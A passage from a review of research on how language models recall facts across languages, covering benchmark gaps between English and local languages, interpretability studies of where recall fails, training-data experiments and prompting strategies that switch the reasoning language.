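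Guessing inflates both of these columns. A model that guesses independently in each language, with a one-in-four chance each time, will be wrong in both 56% of the time and right only in the original language 19% of the time. If Llama 3.1-8B guessed this way on every question it did not know, luck would put about 14% of its questions in the "original only" column, more than the 13.0% observed. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the same calculation gives about 6% in each column, too little to explain its 13.6%. The near-constant figure could therefore be entirely luck for the weakest models, but most of it is not luck for the strongest.

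### A control for language difficulty

When a model answers a question correctly only in English, it may have trouble with the original language, or it may be able to recall that particular fact only through English. Romanou and colleagues separate these two explanations with a difference-in-differences. They take the region-specific questions that a model got right in English and calculate the share it got wrong in the original language. They then subtract the corresponding share for a comparison group of region-agnostic questions, which require the same reading ability but no local knowledge.

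When the language changed, Llama 3.1-8B lost 57.5% of its correct English answers to region-specific questions and 54.2% of those to region-agnostic ones, a difference of 3.3 points. The largest difference was 5.8 points, for Qwen 3-32B, and the four frontier models ranged from −1.5 to 0.9. Guessing could account for part of the difference. Models know fewer region-specific facts, so more of their correct English answers are lucky guesses, which they seldom repeat in the other language. Answers that are correct only in English are therefore mostly a sign of weak reading or writing in the original language.

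The control doesn't cover the opposite case, questions that models answer correctly in the original language but incorrectly in English. Those questions are needed to tell whether frontier models have local knowledge that they can recall only in the local language. The published accuracies by question type allow a rough check. The table gives accuracy in the original language and in English, with the difference in brackets.

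| Model | Region-agnostic | Region-embedded | Shift towards the original language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1 / 75.5 (+5.6) | 75.2 / 63.3 (+11.9) | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 / 76.0 (+2.7) | 72.5 / 63.4 (+9.1) | 6.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0 / 76.0 (+1.0) | 67.0 / 60.8 (+6.2) | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 72.1 / 73.2 (−1.1) | 62.5 / 55.7 (+6.8) | 7.9 |
| Gemma 4-31B | 70.9 / 72.1 (−1.2) | 57.0 / 51.0 (+6.0) | 7.2 |
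| Gemma 3-27B | 65.2 / 69.2 (−4.0) | 46.9 / 45.5 (+1.4) | 5.4 |
| Qwen 3.5-27B | 64.0 / 68.8 (−4.8) | 43.0 / 41.6 (+1.4) | 6.2 |
| Qwen 3-32B | 64.3 / 71.6 (−7.3) | 43.1 / 45.1 (−2.0) | 5.3 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 56.7 / 66.8 (−10.1) | 45.3 / 45.6 (−0.3) | 9.8 |
| Aya Expanse-32B | 50.0 / 63.0 (−13.0) | 38.7 / 42.2 (−3.5) | 9.5 |
| Apertus-70B | 41.4 / 50.6 (−9.2) | 32.2 / 32.8 (−0.6) | 8.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 36.4 / 53.6 (−17.2) | 32.4 / 38.3 (−5.9) | 11.3 |

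All 23 models with published figures by type, including the 11 not listed here, shift towards the original language on region-embedded questions, by 5.2 to 12.9 points. The frontier models do not shift more than the rest, but they differ on region-agnostic questions, where open-weight models do better in English by 1 to 17 points and three of the four frontier models do better in the original language. Most models seem to have an advantage of similar size in the original language on region-embedded questions, but in the weaker ones a general advantage in English outweighs it. The shifts at the bottom of the table should be given less weight, because models that score near the 25% expected from guessing have little room for any gap on region-embedded questions.

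The frontier models also scored lower on region-embedded questions than on region-anchored ones, by 14.5 points in the original language and 20.9 points in English. Testing only in English would therefore understate these models' knowledge of local facts.

### Model size

Romanou and colleagues found no reliable evidence that the gap between English and the original language narrows as open-weight models get larger. They fitted a regression to the region-agnostic questions, with terms for model size, question language, and their interaction. Larger models were more accurate, and accuracy across all models was lower in the original language. The interaction, which would be positive if the gap narrowed with size, was 0.079, with a 95% interval from −0.214 to 0.447.

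That interval is too wide to show that size makes no difference. If the regression uses natural logarithms, the central estimate implies that a model ten times larger would have about half the gap. The lower end implies more than twice the gap, and the upper end implies a reversal in favour of the original language. Within model families, the raw gaps mostly shrink as models get larger. On region-agnostic questions, English led by 9.2 points in Gemma 3-4B, 6.2 in the 12B version and 4.0 in the 27B version. It led by 16.3 points in Llama 3.1-8B and 10.1 in the 70B version, and by 9.2 in Apertus at both 8B and 70B. The regression also included models with fewer than a billion parameters. These may have small gaps because they score close to chance in both languages, which would hide a narrowing among larger models.

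The regression excludes the frontier models because their developers do not publish model sizes. These models' results could reflect a benefit from scale or from more multilingual training data.

### Whether translation explains the frontier models' lead

GPT-5.5 translated the questions into English, and people did not fully check the translations. A mistranslated name or missing clue would lower every model's English score, so translation errors could explain why frontier models did better in the original language. Such errors cannot easily explain the difference between the two groups of models, because all of them answered the same English text and the open-weight models still did better in English than in the original language. If the translations are bad, the frontier models' advantage in the original language is overstated and the open-weight models' advantage in English is understated.

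The region-agnostic questions suggest that some loss did occur. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 5.6 points higher on them in the original language, although local knowledge should not matter there. Models may also have seen some of these exams online in the original wording during pretraining, which would produce the same pattern. Subtracting each frontier model's region-agnostic difference from its region-specific lead leaves 3.9 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 4.1 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 4.5 for GPT-5.5 and 5.4 for GPT-5.4-mini. These adjusted leads are more similar than the raw ones and give a more cautious estimate of the advantage from local facts.

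These estimates of the gap could still be too high, because translation probably distorts a question about a regional dish more than one about algebra. Language and linguistics is the largest subject in INCLUDE-2.0, with 28,000 questions, about one in eight. Questions about spelling or word meaning may make little sense in English, and if many of them count as region-embedded, they would widen the measured gap for reasons that have little to do with recalling facts.

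Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, reduced this problem by hiring native speakers to rate translations and keeping only the good ones. They took culture-specific questions in 13 languages from regional benchmarks and had Claude Sonnet 4 translate them into English. For comparison, they used culture-agnostic questions from Global-MMLU, which contains English exam questions in translation. They then tested about 80 models with the Rasch model, a statistical method that gives each question a difficulty and each model an ability on a common scale. The probability of a correct answer is:

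P(correct) = σ(ability − difficulty)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A question has the same difficulty in both languages, so the difference between a model's abilities in the two languages measures the language gap independently of question difficulty. On this scale, a drop of 0.79 lowers a model's accuracy from 50% to about 31%.

On culture-agnostic questions, English led for every model and language in the main results, by 0.79 on average. On culture-specific questions, the local language led for Chinese (by 0.48) and French (by 0.42), while English was level or ahead for most others. Subtracting the first gap from the second left a local-language advantage in 98% of model-language combinations. This advantage did not depend on the amount of text in the language, but it was larger in models from the region. These results support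 the interpretation of INCLUDE-2.0 that a general lead for English hides a local advantage in weaker models.

However, the culture-agnostic questions were written in English and translated into other languages, while the culture-specific ones were translated into English. If translation in either direction lowers scores by a few points, it lowers the local-language score on culture-agnostic questions and the English score on culture-specific ones, and both errors enlarge the advantage that Zhang and colleagues report. This effect would also explain why most frontier models did better in the original language on region-agnostic questions in INCLUDE-2.0, where the original was not English, while Zhang and colleagues found English ahead on questions written in English. Careful selection reduces the error in the culture-specific questions, but only writing questions independently in each language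 would remove it.

### MultiLoKo and short answers

All the questions in INCLUDE-2.0 and in Zhang and colleagues' study are multiple choice, so a model can find the right option by eliminating the others. *MultiLoKo* (Hupkes and Bogoychev, 2025) uses short free-text answers instead. Its questions are based on paragraphs from the most visited Wikipedia pages in each of 31 languages. Annotators discarded internationally famous topics, then native speakers wrote 500 questions per language about the rest, and other people reviewed and answered them. The benchmark includes both human and Google Translate translations of the questions. An answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches a listed answer. The main results cover 250 of the 500 questions per language.

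The best of the 11 models, Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered only 34.4% correctly on average. The "mother tongue effect" is the score in the language the question was written in minus the score on the same questions in English:

| Model | Average score in the original languages | Mother tongue effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.4% | +6.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34.3% | +6.4 |
| GPT-4o | 34.0% | +3.1 |
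| Llama 3.1 405B Chat | 27.7% | +4.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.9% | +2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Chat | 21.7% | +0.5 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 21.6% | −2.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.7% | +2.5 |
| Mixtral 8x22B-it | 10.1% | −5.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B instruct | 2.5% | −1.5 |

This broadly agrees with INCLUDE-2.0. Strong models do better in the original language, and weak ones do as well or better in English. Llama 3.1 405B had the largest effect even though its weights are public, so the direction of the gap seems to depend on a model's strength in the languages rather than on whether it is open. The two benchmarks give different results for the chat version of Llama 3.1-70B, which scored 2.6 points higher in English on the region-specific questions of INCLUDE-2.0 but showed little gap on MultiLoKo. INCLUDE-2.0 covers 60 more languages than MultiLoKo, many of them low-resource, which would favour English.

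MultiLoKo scores answers by exact match, so it marks a correct answer in a full sentence as wrong. Chat models often ignored the instruction to give only a short answer, especially in English. This gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an apparent mother tongue effect of 24.2 points, and Hupkes and Bogoychev excluded the model from their comparison of languages. The untuned base versions of Llama and Qwen followed the format better and still favoured the original language by 2.5 to 6.4 points, so formatting does not account for the whole effect.

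Every model scored lower on the Google Translate versions than on the human translations, by 0.4 to 5.8 points on average and by as much as 22 points in single languages. This comparison almost certainly concerns translations out of English, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost up to 20.8 points in one language and could hardly have lost that much in English, where it scored only about 3% on average. Machine translation can therefore lower scores by about as much as the frontier models' lead in INCLUDE-2.0, but the comparison does not show how much GPT-5.5's translations into English lowered them. Human translations of a sample of the INCLUDE-2.0 questions could settle this.

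Neither benchmark closely resembles ordinary use. In *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Liu, Xiong and Schütze (2026) asked for facts indirectly, for example by describing a person who travels to a country and needs to know its official language. Recall generally fell in all five languages tested, though less in larger models. INCLUDE-2.0 also doesn't control which language a model reasons in. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports that some models do not answer or reason in the language of the prompt, and that Qwen3-32B answered Swahili prompts in Swahili only about half the time. A model can therefore score well on Swahili questions while reasoning and answering in English.

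### Facts that models miss in every language

Asking a question in another language doesn't help if the model never learned the fact. Romanou and colleagues call a question "knowledge-dark" if 23 models as a group do no better than chance on it both in English and in the original language. They found that 13.6% of the region-anchored and region-embedded questions were knowledge-dark. The share was 34.2% for Ghana and 30.0% for Nigeria, each with more than 5,000 questions. Qatar, Israel and Hungary had shares above 30%, but from fewer than 260 questions each.

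Because chance is 25%, up to five of the 23 models, including all four frontier models, could answer a dark question correctly. Some dark questions may also be faulty. In Nigeria, 15.9% of the questions were significantly below chance, more than the 14.1% that were at chance. Models that lacked a fact would guess and score about 25%. Scoring well below that requires many models to prefer the same wrong option, perhaps because it is tempting or because the answer key is wrong. The dark share is therefore better read as an upper limit on what the models as a group had not learned.

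Afolabi and colleagues ran an independent check for Nigeria, using free-text answers and newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Native speakers of Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin wrote 100 questions about population and health statistics and then translated them into English. The researchers asked the same questions about the United Kingdom and the United States to vary the country and the language separately.

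In English, the eight models averaged 49–50% on the British and American figures but only 20% on the Nigerian ones. None exceeded 31% on Nigerian statistics in any language. Switching from English to Yorùbá lowered accuracy by 9 points on average for Nigeria and by 22–24 points for the other two countries, where accuracy was higher to begin with. When Afolabi and colleagues kept the question in a Nigerian language but requested the answer in English, accuracy changed by only −0.9 to +1.9 points, which suggests that the models lacked the figures and were not merely failing to express them.

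The strongest models did not gain from the local language here as they did in INCLUDE-2.0. Claude Opus 5 scored 28% in English and 21–26% in the Nigerian languages. GPT-5.6 scored 28% in English, 31% in Igbo and 22% in Yorùbá, but with 100 questions per language, a three-point difference is too small to mean much. The local language helps with facts that people mainly write about in that language. English is Nigeria's official language and its statistical agencies publish in it, so a model has to transfer knowledge from English to answer a question in Yorùbá about the fertility rate.

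The result also reflects a narrower gap than general ignorance of Nigeria. Of the 100 Nigerian answers, 81 come from one survey report, so a model that had never learned the report's tables would miss most of the test. When Afolabi and colleagues extended the questions, in English only, to all 54 African countries, their best model answered 96% of the questions on culture and 98% of those on politics, but only 26% of those on statistics.

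## Where the fact is lost inside the model

Researchers cannot tell from a low score in Yorùbá alone why a model failed, so they examine the calculations it makes between the question and the answer. They need the model's weights to do this, which is why the evidence comes from open models, most with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

A language model processes text in a series of layers (Llama-3.2-3B has 28). It represents each token as a list of numbers, called an activation, which every layer updates. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every possible next token. The "logit lens" applies the same conversion after an earlier layer to show which token is most probable at that point. In activation patching, researchers save an activation from one prompt and insert it while the model processes another. If the output changes, the activation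 carried the information behind the change. Researchers can also train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict a property from the activations, such as whether a claim is true.

### From the question to a shared representation

The same question in Chinese and in English starts out as different tokens, but the model's activations for the two versions soon become similar. Wang and colleagues measured this on KLAR questions with LLaMA2-7B in 12 languages and BLOOM-560M in seven. At the last token, the similarity between activations for English and for the other languages peaked at around 0.8 (1 means the same direction) in the middle layers, then fell in the final ones.

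High similarity is weak evidence by itself, because KLAR prompts often end in the same token, a colon. The researchers therefore also compared questions that differ in content. Questions about different relations, such as Canada's capital and Spain's official language, became less alike from about layer 9. Questions about the capitals of Canada and Spain began to diverge at layer 12 in LLaMA2 and layer 15 in BLOOM. The same question in two languages stayed similar until layer 28 in LLaMA2 and layer 19 in BLOOM. The models seem to identify the type of fact, then find the answer, in much the same way in every language.

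Patching experiments support this. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) used patching on translation prompts and concluded that models represent concepts independently of language. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) patched activations in 10 languages. In models that generate text from left to right, information about the relation reached the last token before information about the output language did. These models therefore encoded the subject and relation largely independently of language, but extracted the answer in a language-specific way.

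The shared representation is not always English. When Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens to Chinese questions, LLaMA2's middle layers produced mostly English words, but BLOOM's produced a mixture that included French, Spanish and German. English made up 89.7% of LLaMA2's training data and 31.3% of BLOOM's.

At this stage, a model can fail to register what the question asks. Lu and colleagues checked whether the word for the relation became the top candidate at the last token of the prompt, such as "religion" for a prompt about Thailand's main religion. At layer 16 of Llama-3.2-3B, this happened for 43.3% of English prompts and 32.7% of prompts in other languages. A model can also fail to connect a name with its English form, as with Dijon in Hindi. *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025) tested models on KLAR's questions and on translating names in the same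 17 languages. According to Ahmad and colleagues, it found that consistency is linked to how well names align across languages.

### Looking up the fact

In Llama-3.2-3B, the correct English answer begins to emerge around layer 15 and peaks around layer 21, but it emerges less often when the question is in another language. Adding five worked examples in the language of the question to the prompt brought the rate much closer to the English one. Lu and colleagues then averaged the activations from such prompts and added the result at layer 3 while the model answered questions without examples. This also raised the rate, although the added values were the same for every question and so could not contain the answers. In at least some of the failures, therefore, the model has stored the fact but does not retrieve it.

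Von Rad and colleagues note that further training on parallel texts can improve a model's translation without improving its recall of facts across languages, and they report a similar pattern in their own results.

Another way to study the lookup is to edit a fact in one language and check it in others, as *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* did with models of 7 billion parameters. Of these, BLOOM-7B shared the most factual knowledge between languages with different scripts. On average, it could answer in the second language 36% of the questions it got right in the first, but an edit carried over only 8.4% of the time. Sharing was strongest between languages with the same script.

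Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, worked out why edits fade. The editing methods treat part of a layer as a memory, in which a matrix W turns a key k, which represents the subject, into a value v, which encodes the answer. The method ROME changes W so that the English key k₁ produces a new value. If r₁ is the change in the value for the English key, the change for the same subject's key in another language, k₂, is α · r₁, where

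α = (k₁ᵀ C⁻¹ k₂) / (k₁ᵀ C⁻¹ k₁)

and C summarises the keys that the layer meets in ordinary text. The whole edit carries over if α is 1, and none of it does if α is 0. In Llama-3.1-8B, α reached about 0.4 for German near layer 12 but stayed below 0.08 for Hindi and Urdu in every layer. The change that the other language needs, r₂, also points largely in a different direction from r₁. Even a perfect match between the keys would therefore leave an error of r₂ − r₁.

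After an edit with AlphaEdit, a related method, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 97.0% of English cases, 89.6% of German, 58.7% of Hindi, 57.9% of Chinese and 54.1% of Urdu. The last three figures may reflect little real transfer, because a model that did not know the original fact in one of those languages would already prefer the new answer about half the time.

When an edit to a fact in one language doesn't carry over to others, that is weaker evidence than it seems that the model stores a separate copy of the fact for each language. Verma and colleagues point out that an editing method may change a different layer from the one where the model stores the fact. An edit made in English could add a new answer that only English questions trigger, without changing an older fact that all languages share.

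### Choosing the words of the answer

In LLaMA2, the English answer and its equivalent in the question's language both rise in rank from layer 12. After layer 28, the English word falls in rank while the word in the question's language keeps rising. The same switch happens in BLOOM at layer 19.

*Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang et al.) attributes inconsistent answers to the model's switch to the output language. When a model got a fact right in English but wrong in another language, the correct answer rose in rank through the middle layers much as it does when the model succeeds, but a wrong answer overtook it in the final layers. For example, when asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, LLaMA2 reached "Ottawa" in its middle layers and then output the Chinese name for Toronto.

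This appears to contradict Lu and colleagues, who found no correct English answer partway through the model in 78.3% of errors, but the two groups counted different errors. Wang and colleagues left out facts that the model missed in English, which removes most of those it never learned, while Lu and colleagues counted every error. LLaMA2-7B also answered 71.5% of KLAR questions correctly on average, while Llama-3.2-3B got only 21.3% of Lu and colleagues' questions right. Finally, Wang and colleagues plot average rankings, which do not show what share of errors arises at the switch.

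Their attempted repair gives a rough idea of that share. They replaced the last layers with a linear function, fitted separately for each language on questions the model already answered correctly. Average accuracy rose to 76.1% in LLaMA2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM, which removed about one error in six or seven. The function may be too crude to repair every faulty switch, but the result is close to the 21.7% of errors in which Lu and colleagues found the right English answer but the wrong final word. Both studies are consistent with the switch causing a sizeable minority of errors.

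Poor translation ability only partly explains the failures at this step. Llama-3.2-3B translated 56.1% of the answers correctly when asked to do so directly, but when it had already formed the correct English answer to a question, it produced the right word in the other language only 39.6% of the time. Its activations in the layers that handle translation were only partly similar in the two tasks. When Lu and colleagues added the average difference between the two sets of activations at layer 21, the success rate rose to 67.7%.

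### What a probe finds before the verdict

Ahmad and colleagues tested whether information about a fact is present inside a model before it judges a claim true or false. In each of eight models, from 3 to 70 billion parameters, they trained a linear probe on the activations from half of their claims, then compared the probe with the model's own verdicts on the other half. They scored both by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

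The clearest case is Llama-3B in Arabic, where the model's verdict scored 0.523 and the probe 0.871. Averaged over all eight models, the results were as follows:

| | English | Other seven languages |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | 0.935 | 0.910 |
| Model's verdict | 0.870 | 0.823 |
| Lost between probe and verdict | 0.066 | 0.086 |

The models' verdicts are worse outside English, by an average of 0.046. The probe is also worse outside English, which accounts for 0.026 of this gap and suggests that the activations contain less information about the claim. The remaining 0.021 is lost between the activations and the verdict (the figures do not add up exactly because of rounding). The two smallest models, with gaps of 0.116 and 0.130, dominate the average. The gap is only 0.014 for Llama-70B and 0.006 for Qwen-32B, so most of the information loss that the probe found is in small models.

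A probe can extract information that the model never uses, so its score alone does not prove that the model holds a fact but fails to access it. Ahmad and colleagues shifted and rotated the activations in each language to align them with the English ones, at no more than three layers. A rotation preserves all distances and cannot add information about a particular claim, yet Llama-3B's verdicts in Arabic improved from 0.523 to 0.841. When the rotation was fitted on randomly matched claims, the models did worse than with no rotation. Some of the information was therefore already present and usable.

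However, the probe may not have detected a stored fact. Each false claim pairs a real subject with a wrong answer, and a model could represent that pairing as unlikely without having stored the right answer. The claims also supply an answer, so the model doesn't have to produce one, and because its verdicts are only in English, the study doesn't test the switch that Wang and colleagues blame. The "read-out" loss in this study is a failure to turn an internal judgement into a verdict.

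### Facts removed from the Persian training text

None of these experiments controls what is in a model's training data. If a model knows a country's capital in both English and Persian, it may have transferred the fact or learned it separately in each language. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* separates the two by removing facts from the Persian text. The researchers continued pretraining a 572-million-parameter English model on 60.5 billion tokens of Persian, in several versions. They then tested it on 500 facts, each with five options chosen to be hard to tell apart.

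| Persian text used in training | Share of text removed | Accuracy in Persian | Accuracy in Persian on facts right in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26.0% | 27.5% |
| All | 0% | 46.6% | 59.7% |
| No sentences naming both subject and answer | 0.61% | 40.0% | 48.9% |
| No sentences naming the subject | 8.50% | 32.4% | 39.9% |
| Random sentences removed | 7.79% | 47.2% | 61.6% |

Removing random sentences did no harm, so the drop comes from losing the facts rather than having less text. Removing only the sentences that name both the subject and the answer was not enough, probably because documents also spread facts across several sentences.

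The fourth row is the best test of transfer because the model had never seen the subjects' names in Persian. It correctly answered 39.9% of the Persian questions that it got right in English, compared with 24.4% of those it got wrong in English. This difference is 15.5 points, compared with 3.4 points for the model with no Persian training. Learning Persian from other text therefore made some English facts available in Persian, roughly 12 points' worth, but most remained unavailable.

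Transfer depended heavily on how often the subject appeared in English. For subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions, accuracy in Persian was close to that of a model with no Persian training. For subjects with between 100,000 and 10 million, it was 46–51%. Even among subjects with 1 to 10 million English mentions, the model trained on all the Persian text reached 82%, compared with 51% for the model whose Persian training text never included their names.

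Lucky guesses could explain part of this pattern. With five options, a model will answer some questions about rare subjects correctly in English by chance, without any knowledge to transfer to Persian. Subjects from the Persian-speaking world had a median of only 284 English mentions, against 196,000 for the others. The model scored 21.1% on them in English, about what guessing would give. That is about 24 correct answers out of 114, of which about six were also correct in Persian. The published comparison, in which 25.0% of Persian-related facts transferred and 41.5% of general ones did, is therefore weak evidence about whether Persian-related facts that the model knows are harder to transfer.

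Familiarity with the name alone did not help. In another version, the researchers replaced the sentences about each subject with neutral ones that kept the Persian name but stated no fact. Accuracy in Persian fell to 28.0%, below the 32.4% for models that never saw the name, possibly because the repetitive sentences harmed training.

### Invented facts that appear in one language

The Persian experiment removes facts after a model has learned English. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, instead added facts while training models from scratch on two languages. They wrote 2,048 facts about invented things, such as a company called Cultramive that sells silver-plated bicycles. Documents stating each fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, with every combination of counts across the two. The researchers then tested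 the models in both languages with multiple-choice questions.

The researchers fitted a straight line to the results:

accuracy in A = a + b_A × (mentions in A) + b_B × (mentions in B)

For answers in language A, the score is 100 × b_B / b_A, which is the value of reading the fact in language B as a percentage of the value of reading it in A. The published figures average both directions.

| Training languages | Model size (parameters) | Score |
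|---|---|---|
| English and Arabic | 360 million | 0.9% |
| English and Arabic | 7 billion | 5.9% |
| English and Russian | 360 million | 1.9% |
| Two copies of English with separate tokens | 360 million | −2.6% |
| Two copies of English with separate tokens | 7 billion | −1.5% |
| English and Arabic rewritten word by word in English tokens | 360 million | 12.6% |

In the smaller English–Arabic model, about 110 mentions in one language had the same effect as one in the other. More surprisingly, nothing carried over between two copies of English that had the same grammar and meanings but used different token numbers. The negative scores are noise around zero. The model had learned a similar structure for both copies without learning which tokens corresponded.

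Gaber and colleagues then made the copies overlap by tying part of each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it at the model's input, to its counterpart's. The score was 8.6% with 20% of the embedding tied and 82.7% with 50% tied. In English and Arabic, replacing each Arabic word with an English equivalent raised the score to 12.6%, but spelling Arabic in Latin letters without translating it gave a score of −0.3%. Sharing tokens helps only if they mean the same thing in both languages. This may explain why scripts mattered so much in the editing experiments, since related languages with the same script share many names and similar words.

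The straight line is an approximation, because accuracy rises quickly with the first mentions and then levels off. The models are also small and the facts are simple. No invented fact appeared much more than 1,000 times in a language, and the Persian study also found almost no transfer at about that frequency. A model might still transfer facts about France that appear millions of times in its training data, but not facts about an obscure company.

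### Separate stores, faulty access and guessing

Guessing from surface cues explains why models often seem to share more knowledge across languages than they do. In the Persian study, of the Persian-related questions that the model with no Persian training got right in English, it also got 44.2% right in Persian when the wrong options were random, and 29.2% when they were hard. A model can match an Iranian-looking name to an Iranian city without knowing the fact if the other options are in Europe. Guessing does not explain the transfer that remained with hard options, or why aligning activations improved verdicts on the same claims.

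Cues probably have to come from the subject of the fact. Liu and colleagues added people with Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or English names to English questions about countries and other subjects. The name's origin typically changed accuracy by about one point. But the people were not the subjects of the facts, so the result does not show that names have no effect when a model is asked where the person comes from.

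Separate stores of facts for each language would explain why Gaber and colleagues found almost no transfer, why edits fade between scripts, and why a model needs to read about most subjects in Persian to answer in Persian. According to Gaber and colleagues, *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* found by observation that frequency in the language itself mattered most, with transfer a smaller effect that depended on script. But separate stores don't easily explain why models recover answers when researchers add no facts. Worked examples, added activations and rotations all raise accuracy, as does Diskind and colleagues' approach of moving between languages while the model answers. Completely separate stores would also make it odd for a Chinese question to call up "Ottawa" in English, though the English word may only be the nearest label for a shared concept in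 a model trained mostly on English.

A shared store with faulty access explains those recoveries and the probe results, but it explains the results with invented facts less well. Gaber and colleagues tested only the answers, so a fact learned in Arabic could be in the weights but inaccessible in English. With the two copies of English, however, the model had no correspondence between the tokens, so there is little difference between a fact being inaccessible and being stored separately.

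The experiments also tested different kinds of facts. Most recoveries concern facts such as currencies, capitals and official languages, which a model could have read in every language it knows, so it may need only a better signal to use them. The invented facts were rare in the training data and appeared mainly or only in one language, like many of the region-embedded facts that frontier models answer correctly in the local language and miss in English. For such facts, the training-data experiments suggest that small models form few links between languages. A more direct test would be to train a model on invented facts in one language, then try the same worked examples, added activations and rotations in the other. If the model could then recall the facts, they would already have been in a shared store.

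## Recovering facts by changing the language of the question or the reasoning

Adding activations, as Lu and colleagues did, requires access to a model's weights. Users of commercial models control only the prompt, but they can tell a model to work on a question in another language. The most common method is the English pivot, in which the model translates the question into English, answers it there and translates the answer back. According to Diskind and colleagues, *Do Multilingual Language Models Think Better in English?* (2024) found that the pivot often helps, while *Language Specific Knowledge* (2025) found that models answer some questions better in another language, especially questions about a particular culture.

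### English, a chosen language, or many languages

Diskind and colleagues compared these approaches in 17 languages on six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 235B. They used the datasets CLIKE, whose facts appear in every language tested, and ECLeKTic, whose facts each come from a single language edition of Wikipedia. The instructions were always in the language of the question, so a Japanese question came with a Japanese request to translate it into English.

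A model can answer directly, reason in the question's language first, pivot through English, or choose a pivot language after considering where the fact probably comes from. Strategies that use more computation produce about 13 answers to a question, and the model reads them all and picks one. All six models did better on ECLeKTic when they worked in other languages. The table gives accuracy from the detailed results, whose standard errors are consistent with a single model's answers.

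| Strategy | Answers per question | CLIKE | ECLeKTic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 1 | 54.6% | 38.4% |
| Reason in the question's language | 1 | 62.1% | 44.6% |
| Pivot through English | 1 | 66.2% | 47.6% |
| Choose a language by the fact's origin | 1 | 70.4% | 53.1% |
| Reason in the question's language, repeatedly | 13 | 61.2% | 50.6% |
| Use every test language once | one per language | 72.3% | 54.0% |
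| Choose a language by the fact's origin, repeatedly | 13 | 75.0% | 59.3% |

Compared with direct answering, reasoning in the question's language gained about 7 points on CLIKE and 6 on ECLeKTic. The English pivot gained 12 and 9 points respectively, and using the chosen language gained 16 and 15.

Reasoning in the question's original language is the control needed to measure what changing the language adds. A model that translates a question also writes more before it answers, and Calderon and colleagues found that written-out reasoning recovers facts without any change of language. On CLIKE, the English pivot gains 12 points over direct answering, but the model can gain more than half of those by reasoning in the original language. Compared with same-language reasoning, English adds about 4 points on CLIKE and 3 on ECLeKTic, and the chosen language adds a little over 8 on both.

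The control differs from the chosen-language prompt in more than the language of reasoning. The chosen-language prompt tells the model to consider where the fact originates and to reason step by step, while the control only tells it to think first. Considering the origin may help by itself, since Gemini 2.0 Flash did better on ECLeKTic when Goldman and colleagues named the source language. A prompt that asked about the origin but kept the reasoning in the question's language would separate this effect from that of switching languages. The instruction to reason step by step seems to matter less. With a shorter prompt that only told it to choose the language where the information was most likely to be found, the model scored 70.6% on CLIKE and about 50% on ECLeKTic.

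The benefit also depends heavily on the language of the question. These are the CLIKE results for six of the 13 languages:

| Question in | Direct | Reasoning in the same language | English pivot | Chosen language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.5% | 72.6% | 66.5% | 75.5% |
| French | 64.4% | 70.7% | 70.5% | 74.9% |
| Russian | 50.2% | 58.1% | 63.8% | 67.5% |
| Arabic | 43.3% | 52.1% | 58.8% | 67.0% |
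| Japanese | 39.3% | 52.6% | 67.2% | 66.8% |
| Bengali | 44.4% | 44.8% | 61.2% | 64.5% |

Choosing a language gains 3 to 4 points over the control in English and French, but 14 to 20 in Arabic, Japanese and Bengali. The model may well have read these facts in Bengali and still recalled them better through another language. This pattern fits the editing experiments, in which languages with different scripts shared few facts.

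On ECLeKTic, even English questions were answered better when the model could switch to another language (56.2% against 49.2% for the control). Pivoting through English can also make a model get a fact wrong. Asked in Portuguese what goes into the drink gloriao besides burnt sugar, boiled water and aguardente, a model that pivoted through English answered lemon zest. When it reasoned in Portuguese, it gave the right answer, coffee.

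On ECLeKTic, the model scored 53.1% when it chose which language to use and 51.0% when Diskind and colleagues supplied the true source language. The difference is small and may come from the extra reasoning in the prompt, but it suggests that the model usually picks a useful language without being told.

### What the extra tokens buy

Diskind and colleagues count the average number of tokens used per question, including the prompt, the response and the step that combines several answers. By their count, reasoning in the question's language and reasoning in a chosen language use the same number of tokens. Generating 13 answers uses roughly 13 times as many, plus the tokens for combining them.

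On CLIKE, a majority vote over 13 attempts in the question's language did no better than one attempt, and another way of combining them reached only 64.0%. A single answer in a chosen language did better than all 13 attempts combined on both CLIKE and ECLeKTic. Twelve more answers in chosen languages added another 4.6 points on CLIKE and 6.2 on ECLeKTic.

Instead of answering in every language, the model can predict the three most useful languages and answer in each. This scored 54.8% on ECLeKTic, about the same as using every language, but 70.6% on CLIKE, no better than using a single chosen language. Working in two languages within one response did not help. In 99% of such responses, the model kept the answer it had reached in the first language.

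The gains may be smaller in the frontier models of late 2026. Diskind and colleagues switched off Gemini 2.5 Flash's built-in thinking so that they could read all of its reasoning. Newer models usually reason before they answer, sometimes in a language other than the prompt's, and may already do some of this without being instructed to.

### One right answer among 13

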